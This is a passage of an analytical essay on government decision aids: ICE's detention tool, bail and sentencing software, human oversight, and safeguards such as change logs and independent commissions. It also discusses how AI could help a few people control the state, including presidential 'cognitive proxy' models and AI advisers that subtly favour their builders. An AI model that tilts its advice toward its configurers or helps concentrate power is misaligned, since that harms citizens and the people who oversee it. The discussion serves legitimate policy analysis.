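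Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require a public procedure only when an update amounts to amending the rule that the system applies. Agencies would also keep a file on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The proposal is not current law. It would bind the body that configures the system, but its effect would depend on who decides which updates are material, because an agency judging its own updates would be tempted to call most of them maintenance.

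Testing each update on old cases is one way to reduce this temptation. The agency would run last year's files through the old and new versions and count how many recommendations change. A law could require public comment if more than, say, 2% changed. Removing "release" from ICE's tool would have changed every recommendation to release, so it would have exceeded this threshold if those recommendations made up more than 2% of the total. An overall percentage could miss a change that affected only a small group, so the rule would also need a separate threshold for groups such as asylum seekers or people under 23.

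### Why Ben Green distrusts human oversight

Much of the law described so far assumes that a person can catch a tool's mistakes. Ben Green tested this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies from several countries. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Others require that officials be free to override the tool, and a third group requires "meaningful" human involvement.

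Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to think people can provide the oversight these policies expect. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and can't reliably tell the two apart. A policy that depends on their oversight may do harm, because it makes a flawed tool look safe and moves the blame from the agency that chose the tool to the official who used it. Dedyaev makes the same point about welfare agencies, where a reviewer may legitimise a result instead of correcting it.

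The bail research from the mid-Atlantic city supports Green on accuracy. But an official can limit a configuring body's power without being more accurate than its tool. Virginia's judges refused to treat young defendants as harshly as the scoring system implied, and New York's officials blocked mandatory drug sentences long before such software existed. If a ministry might misuse the tool's settings, officials who sometimes refuse to comply have some value even when they are mediocre at prediction.

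So Green's findings are a better argument against relying on human oversight alone than against having it. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show, before adopting a tool, that an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

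Requiring a review before adoption would limit the body that configures the tool, but mainly at that point. The version of ICE's tool that could recommend release might well have passed such a review in 2012. Unless later changes also needed approval, the agency could still have removed that option in 2017.

### Design rules for the official's screen

Some safeguards change how the official works with the tool. They can weaken the effect of a bad setting or make it visible, but they don't restrict which settings the configuring body chooses.

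The official could record her own view before the advice appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this sort in a 2021 experiment in which people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it relied less on wrong suggestions than those who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, though they liked these designs less. Choosing ingredients is very different from sentencing someone. The medical experts described earlier also recorded an estimate first, and bad advice still overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of their assessments.

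Recording judges' first views is therefore more useful for measuring a tool's influence than for preventing it. If first views average 12 months and final sentences average 14 after a settings change, the court can see what the change did. At ten minutes a case, a Shenzhen judge with 744 cases would spend 124 hours a year recording first views, or about 6% of a 2,000-hour year. Recording them in a random tenth of cases would take about 12 hours and still give the court enough data to spot a large shift. The judge's superiors should not see her individual entries, or she may start to write down whatever she expects the software to recommend.

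Requiring the same explanation for either decision is easier to justify. In the bail model, having to write a page before releasing someone against the tool's advice lowered the judge's cutoff from 20% to 10%. If she must also write a page to detain him, her cutoff returns to 20% because the burden is equal.

Explaining every decision would waste a lot of time, and officials would soon paste in the same sentence for every case. A better version would ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, which the software picks after the official has decided. The caseworker in the earlier example, who gets 60 recommendations a day, would spend half an hour on six five-minute explanations, compared with an hour for explaining her 12 rejections. The agency would learn less about why staff reject advice, but it would begin to learn something about why they accept it. If managers still count only rejections,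 though, overriding the software would remain a career risk even when the paperwork is equal.

A court could also send deviation alerts to the judge alone, so she doesn't have to defend herself to the person who decides on her promotion. No court appears to have compared private alerts with shared ones, so there is no good evidence yet on how much keeping them private would change sentences. But a judge who has taken a bribe will ignore a private warning. Court leaders could still receive totals that don't identify anyone, and an appeal court could correct individual sentences. The case for some outside access to alerts is stronger where appeals are slow or the appeal judges are also corrupt. It would then be safer to send the alerts to an inspector with no say over promotions than to the court's president.

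### Design rules for changing the settings

A public change log takes little work to keep and applies to the body that configures the tool. For every version, it would give the date, the old and new settings, who approved the change, and the results of running past cases through both. Without such a log, New York lawyers had to work out what ICE had done from a spreadsheet of individual decisions. To protect an enforcement operation, an agency could publish some entries late, but it should have to deposit them with a court or auditor on the day of the change so that nobody can rewrite them later.

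Publishing the log before a change takes effect would be better still, because a bad change can take years to undo. Dedyaev describes MiDAS, a Michigan system that falsely accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. A single administrative decision switched it on, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

A log is useful only if someone reads it, and the people the tool affects have the strongest reason to do so. They should receive the recommendation in their own case, the facts behind it, the software version, and a note of whether the official followed the recommendation. Loomis received only some of this information. The detained immigrants whom ICE assessed received none of it, and neither do Chinese defendants when prosecutors consult sentencing software.

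Article 86 of the AI Act will give many people affected by high-risk systems the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. It applies to the deployer, so it covers the agency as well as the caseworker. But people can't ask for an explanation of a tool they have never heard of, so the agency would have to tell them about it before they ask.

Access of this kind has drawbacks. Vendors may raise their prices if they have to reveal how a system works, and many people will need a lawyer or an advice charity before they can use the information. Applicants may also learn which answers earn more points. Most of the facts on Virginia's published scoring sheet, such as age and earlier convictions, are hard to fake, but the risk of gaming is greater for a tool that depends on interviews, such as Australia's aged care assessment. Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming by insiders, however,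 as the Boston housing clerks showed.

The strongest safeguard would be to take control of the settings away from the body that wants a particular result. An independent commission could approve the thresholds, options and override rules, while the agency ran the tool. Virginia's sentencing commission is a partial example. It is part of the state's judicial branch, but it set its cutoff to meet the legislature's target for diverting offenders, so the cutoff was still not neutral.

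A cleaner division of work would have the legislature decide how to weigh a missed court date against a night in jail. The commission's statisticians would maintain the predictions and calculate the threshold that follows from that choice. The agency could fix a plain error at once, but the fix would lapse after 30 days unless the commission approved it.

Such a commission would need money and staff for as long as the tool runs. Scotland's sentencing information system lapsed partly because nobody had planned for either. The US government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, so a commission there would have to concentrate on the 445 that agencies rated high-impact, or on a smaller group that affects people's liberty or income.

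Independence may also be hard to secure by statute in the United States. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended the long-standing rule that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president, as Caputo explains. A federal commission that controlled ICE's thresholds could now answer to the same president as ICE. A state could still place a commission within its own judiciary, as Virginia has done. Congress could also write the most important settings into law, so that changing them would take a vote.

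## Could decision aids help a few people control the state?

Rulers have always needed officials to carry out their orders, and some legal scholars and AI researchers fear that AI could make those officials much easier to steer. For decision aids, the argument has five premises:

1. Officials limit rulers by delaying, refusing or leaking.
2. Decision aids can weaken this limit while the officials stay in their jobs.
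3. Few people control the settings.
4. Language models can extend such advice to almost any decision that officials make in writing.
5. Courts, legislatures and the public do not gain enough strength from AI to make up for the loss.

If all five premises are true, a small group could direct far more of what the state does than past rulers could. There is good evidence for some of them, but others are mostly forecasts.

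### A president's wishes in every office

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen in the United States. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues that the main limit on presidents within their own branch has been practical, because one person can't know what nearly 3 million employees are doing. President Truman predicted in 1952 that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders, "And nothing will happen."

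Rozenshtein lists five ways in which AI could strengthen a president. Four of them would expand what he can do, through lasting emergency powers, automated law enforcement, mass propaganda and secret military systems that act too fast for anyone to oversee. The fifth would give him closer control over how officials decide, and it would work roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts.
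2. Agencies run memos, agendas and recommendations through the model to check whether they match his priorities.
3. Aides show him a sample of the model's answers from time to time and correct it where he disagrees.

Rozenshtein calls such a model a "cognitive proxy". A president now has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but with a proxy he could have an "opinion" on every wetlands permit and organic food label.

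The sampling step would give the president little control. If aides showed him ten answers a week, he would see 520 a year, or little more than one for each of the roughly 400 agencies he is supposed to supervise. Almost all the other answers would depend on the people who chose the training material and wrote the model's instructions. The proxy might therefore give more power to a small White House team than to the president himself.

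In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith doubted that a system could reliably learn a president's wishes within three to five years. He gave the example of an American attack on a boat during the campaign near Venezuela, in which a commander carried out a second strike that President Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted. Rozenshtein agreed that this president's preferences are unstable, but replied that the system only has to reflect a president's wishes better than the existing chain of officials does. He said it would matter most for obscure decisions that no political appointee is watching.

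That reply is reasonable but hard to test. Researchers could ask a model and a group of senior aides to predict the president's choices before he makes them. But the president may have no preference about an obscure labelling rule, so nobody could say whether the model's prediction was right.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, a follow-up to Rozenshtein's lecture, DiNapoli (2026) expects the bigger change to come from sending information up to the president rather than sending his preferences down. DiNapoli imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on classified and public data and suggests courses of action. It might have separate AI agents for each department, or for tasks such as briefings and legal analysis.

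A president who used such a model would himself be an official with a decision aid, and whoever configured the model could steer him. DiNapoli warns that a model that gives the president the answers he wants to hear could create an echo chamber. Most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't legally bind the president. But some of the model's records may fall under the Presidential Records Act, and Congress could refuse to fund the model unless its prompts, outputs and logs were kept.

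### Advising officials is different from replacing them

In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) warn about AI that takes over civil servants' jobs. They compare the civil service to ballast, because its size and continuity make government slow to change course. A president who wants tens of thousands of civil servants to act differently has to persuade or replace them. If software did their work, a future leader could change how it was done "at the press of a button", for instance by redirecting welfare payments from one group to another. They also describe a harmless version, in which AI speeds up routine applications or helps people who don't speak English, under public oversight.

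Rozenshtein's interview covers two possibilities. Officials might have to clear their decisions with an "oracle" trained on the president's preferences, or software might decide benefit and immigration cases by itself. The oracle is still a decision aid, but a strict one, because an official who can't act without its approval has much less freedom than a judge who may ignore a recommended sentence.

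The evidence from bail courts and immigration offices concerns people who could still say no, so it doesn't show what would happen if nobody were there to refuse. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that a human official may fear prosecution under a later president or object on moral grounds. AI systems would have no such reasons to resist by default, and their developers would build them to keep government secrets. The strongest claims about obedient software don't apply to officials who merely receive advice, because a caseworker with a recommendation on her screen can still object to it or tell someone else about it.

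However, computers that start by advising officials can end up replacing them. The Dutch student grants office first gave officials a computer's proposed decision and later did without grant officers. An agency whose staff accept 97% of recommendations may see little reason to keep employing them.

### How much do officials limit rulers?

History supports the claim that officials limit rulers, but the evidence is better for leaking than for refusing. O'Keefe and colleagues list scandals that insiders made public, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. At My Lai and Abu Ghraib, some subordinates committed the abuses and others exposed them. These cases show that a few insiders can be enough to expose an abuse, but they are poor evidence that most people will refuse to take part.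 We also can't learn from them how many abuses nobody reported.

Refusal and delay are easier to find in ordinary administration. Boston's housing clerks defeated a racial integration plan, and New York's district attorney softened mandatory drug sentences.

A president can also weaken this limit by making officials easier to dismiss. Caputo notes that a rule of February 2026 created a class of career posts whose holders the government can dismiss at will. An official in such a post has a strong reason to comply, whether or not a decision aid is used.

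Decision aids could also help a few people control the state through hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the federal personnel office has told agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably exempt from the stricter risk rules. A tool that favoured politically loyal applicants could produce compliant officials without advising them on any case. This misuse is only a possibility, but it would be harder to reverse than a badly set threshold in a decision aid, because the people hired would stay in their jobs after the tool was corrected.

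### Would officials follow advice to break the law?

Decision aids can influence officials who keep the power to decide. Hausman found that when ICE changed its tool in June 2017, the share of immigrants it released fell by about half. But the law allowed officers to choose detention, and many already preferred it.

Routine detention and sentencing decisions do not show that officials would obey a plainly illegal order. If a decision aid recommended jailing an opposition candidate without charge, many officials would probably notice that something was wrong, and some would call a lawyer or a reporter. No study of decision aids has tested anything close to this.

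A ruler might not need decision aids that give blatant advice. Suppose a tax agency has 2,000 auditors who each carry out 50 audits a year, and software chooses whom they audit from 10 million taxpayers, 20,000 of whom have donated to an opposition party. If the software treats everyone alike, it selects about 200 of the donors each year. If someone changes a setting so that donors are five times as likely to be audited, it selects about 1,000.

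The average auditor would see one donor every two years instead of one every ten. About nine in ten auditors would see at most one donor in a given year, and they might not know that the person was a donor. Each audit could be proper, and the abuse would appear only in the totals, so the auditors would have no illegal order to refuse and nothing to leak.

This makes the premise about weakened resistance more plausible, since officials can't resist a change they don't know about. But the people who changed the setting would know, and the engineers who maintain the software might too. Any of them could leak a written rule, which would be stronger evidence than the suspicions of many auditors.

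Officials who do see a problem may also keep quiet if they think someone is watching. Rozenshtein describes how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked federal employees in 2025 to list their weekly accomplishments and used an AI model to judge whether their work was essential. In the interview with Goldsmith, though, he said he didn't know how far the team had got with feeding the replies into the model. He argues that the same technology could search emails and memos for dissent. In some Chinese courts, leaders already receive alerts when a judge departs from a predicted sentence.

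Officials often ignore decision aids. This is a good reason to doubt the more alarming forecasts, but it applies less to an oracle that officials must consult. Pennsylvania's judges could ignore their sentencing tool because nobody checked whether they had read its output. Officials who needed the oracle's clearance couldn't ignore it, but they could reword a memo until it passed.

### Do a few people control the settings?

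A single decision aid can often help a few people control the part of the state that uses it. ICE headquarters changed the recommendations for every field office at once, and a similar change to a benefits tool would need only a few people.

Controlling one tool falls far short of controlling the state, though. Hundreds of separate teams configure federal software, many of them outside government. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully operational AI uses for which agencies gave this information. A president who wanted to adjust all these systems would face a smaller version of Truman's problem, because he or she would have to find the right people in each agency.

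That might change if most agencies came to rely on the same few products or had to follow the same instructions. A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys software for much of the federal government, shows how this could happen. Under the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an AI system "must not refuse" a request because of its vendor's own discretionary policies. Vendors would also have had to apply AI directives from the White House's Office of Management and Budget as far as possible when the government asked. That office could then have influenced AI systems in many agencies.

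After companies objected, the agency proposed a narrower clause in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new version limits the government's use of a language model to the purposes of each contract, whereas the earlier one allowed "any lawful Government purpose". It still requires contractors to follow "unbiased AI principles", which could lead to disputes over who decides what counts as bias. So there is good evidence that a few people can control one tool, but control across the whole government is still only a prediction.

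### How far has the US government got?

Older decision aids worked only where someone could define an outcome and collect data on it. A bail tool, for example, needs records of who missed court. A language model can compare almost any document with a written instruction, so it could check a grant application or a draft rule without data on past outcomes.

The child welfare agency in the US Department of Health and Human Services already uses two AI tools to check grants and job descriptions for conflicts with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that Eric Ueland, a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), suggested using AI more widely to keep the government's work "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent". According to an earlier FedScoop report,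 the child welfare agency lists Palantir, a data analysis company, as the vendor of both tools and says it uses them to speed up reviews and reduce staff workload.

These tools are the closest thing so far to Rozenshtein's proxy. But they check documents against published orders, which anyone can read and challenge in court, whereas a proxy would apply a guess about what the president wants.

The official inventory gives some idea of how widely US federal agencies use AI. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were deployed or in a pilot. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth since 2024 at 105%, from a total of 1,757, while Brookings puts it at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. Some of the increase reflects better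 reporting. For example, NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mostly because it began to include research projects.

Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, so they must meet minimum standards for managing risk. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of these, the Justice Department for 114 and Homeland Security for 55, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing risks.

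The definition of high-impact AI is a poor fit for decision aids because it covers AI that serves as the "principal basis" for a decision, and an agency can nearly always say that its official also considered other things. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had rated as risky in 2024 but did not rate as high-impact in 2025, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

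Adoption has also been slow in some ways, which supports Goldsmith's doubt that the government could build a presidential oracle in the next few years. Brookings found that only about 1,600 of the 56,000 technical jobs the government had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Managers are often wary of experiments, and agencies have to plan their budgets a year and a half ahead. But Ueland says that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies gave at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot in 2025. Giving employees a chatbot is much easier than making its advice count in decisions, but it does create a channel for sending them advice.

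The inventory is a poor guide to power in any case. It leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, other national security uses and whatever DOGE did. It also counts tools rather than the decisions they affect, so a system as widely used as ICE's tool would be a single entry, or none if its rules were too simple to count as AI. Slow adoption is thus a good reason to doubt that a president will soon steer the whole government this way, but it does little to ease worries about the most powerful individual tools. Rozenshtein thinks that a model to score every asylum application would be easy to build today, and that a president could raise or lower its approval rate.

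### Could courts and Congress keep up?

O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to help the president more than it helps the institutions that check him. The executive branch has more tasks to automate and one person in charge, whereas Congress has hundreds of members who disagree. AI might also let an agency act on thousands of people before a court could order it to stop.

Caputo argues the opposite, that AI could help courts and Congress oversee expert agencies. They have struggled to do so partly because they can't read and understand everything those agencies produce. With AI, a judge or a committee's staff could search a huge record with little effort and find the assumptions behind a decision. Caputo would encourage this by having courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI tools.

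Both sides are making forecasts, and which one proves right depends largely on whether the overseers can get the records. Better software could have sped up the analysis of ICE's tool, but New York lawyers first had to sue for the data.

People who are less worried often reply that software leaves logs, so abuse would be easier to expose than when a minister gives instructions over the phone. This argument has some merit, because someone checking a log of settings could find the bias in the tax example within minutes. GSA's first draft clause would have required AI systems to keep an audit trail with a summary of their intermediate steps.

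But a log helps only if someone outside the agency can obtain it. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports on August 2026 guidance about which AI material agencies should preserve. If a prompt or an output doesn't count as a federal record, it may no longer exist when a court asks for it. An agency can also use the same logs to find out which employee opened a file shortly before it appeared in a newspaper.

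### Should elected leaders have this power?

Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why this would be bad. Voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, so an official who quietly blocks a lawful policy is overruling the voters. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could in theory let a new government carry out its voters' wishes faster.

This argument is strong when the policy is lawful and public. It is weaker when a model generates a position on something the president has never considered, because neither he nor the voters chose it. Officials also carry out laws that Congress wrote, and some of those laws require them to judge each case individually. Rozenshtein suggests that people who like the idea should imagine the other party having the same power. He admits, though, that the disagreement is ultimately about whether democracy means control by an elected president or a balance between the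 president, Congress and the civil service.

Some critics of the bureaucracy worry instead that automated systems will make it harder for new leaders to change policy. The Washington Examiner complained in the title of an opinion piece that AI is making the bureaucracy "unfireable". ICE's tool is some evidence for this, since the New York office still released almost nobody during President Biden's last year.

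However, old settings are a poor substitute for resistance by officials. A civil servant can carry out a lawful order and refuse an illegal one, while neglected software obstructs both. A determined leader could also have the settings changed in a day once he knew where to find them.

### The wider fear about AI and power

*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a much larger danger, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. The organisation thinks this could happen through some combination of three developments. A small group might use AI to seize control of a government or its armed forces. AI companies might become so rich that governments serve them instead of citizens. Or people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

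Decision aids fit best into the last of these. 80,000 Hours worries about AI advisers that subtly favour whoever built them, either because someone trained them to or because nobody checked. A tilted recommendation works the same way, except that it influences a caseworker rather than a cabinet or a whole electorate. But 80,000 Hours thinks interfering with people's understanding probably wouldn't produce extreme concentration of power by itself.

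The rest of the case depends mostly on AI replacing workers and soldiers, and perhaps on one company or country gaining a huge lead. Evidence from bail hearings can't show how likely that is. 80,000 Hours also gives reasons power might stay spread out. Today's politicians, companies, voters and journalists would fight to keep their influence, and a would-be dictator might not trust AI systems to stay loyal to him.

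### Approval by Congress

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes requiring the executive branch to get permission from Congress before it uses advanced AI for its most dangerous tasks. Congress would first ban such AI in a set of "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. Agencies could still develop and test systems, but before they could use one, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal covering the system's safeguards, its users and the changes the agency could make later. Congress would then vote on a law allowing only that system.

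The rule about later changes is the most useful part for limiting decision aids. Under such a rule, ICE might have needed a new law to remove the "release" option from its tool.

But O'Keefe suggests approving narrow AI systems in advance, because they seem unlikely to displace many civil servants. That exemption could cover most of the tools that now advise officials, since they influence officials without displacing them. Congress could drop the exemption, but it would then have far more systems to review. At one approval a week, approving the 445 high-impact uses would take more than eight years.

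O'Keefe treats Congress's frequent deadlock as the most compelling objection. Once the ban was law, deadlock would help enforce it, because systems without approval would stay forbidden, though that would include useful ones. Passing the ban is the harder part, because a president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. O'Keefe would punish officials who knowingly broke the ban, but the president's own Justice Department would have to prosecute them, and the president could pardon them.

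### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe has also argued for law-following AI, which would refuse to do anything illegal. This would help most if AI replaced officials, because software that refused illegal orders would restore some of the resistance those officials could have offered. As Rozenshtein points out, nobody yet knows how to train a system to do this reliably, and it is unclear how far Congress could require it.

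The idea has a more basic limit for decision aids. ICE may lawfully detain many of the people it could also release, so a law-following tool could recommend detention every time without ever making an illegal recommendation. O'Keefe accepts that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. To catch the tax abuse, a system would have to check the pattern of audits as well as each audit.

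Someone must also decide what the law means. If the system relied on the administration's own legal opinions, the president's lawyers could approve the conduct it was supposed to refuse. Contracts could weaken the safeguard too. Under the first draft of GSA's clause, a vendor that trained its system to refuse doubtful requests might have had to show that the law, not just company policy, required each refusal.

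### Stronger tools for courts and legislatures

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the executive's AI systems could send reports to congressional committees automatically, and whether developers could build them to comply with court orders. They also raise the possibility of AI tools that let whistleblowers contact an inspector general or Congress without being traced. These are still research questions, and secrecy rules could prevent such measures from being applied to the most sensitive systems.

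O'Keefe also proposes giving Congress its own AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority and some shared staff. Rozenshtein wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on new technology, but he warns that understanding a system doesn't give politicians the will to act.

With even a simple automatic report, Congress could have learned in June 2017 that ICE's tool no longer recommended release, instead of a year later from Reuters. The president's party controlled both houses at the time and might have done nothing, but the minority's staff would have had strong reason to tell the press.
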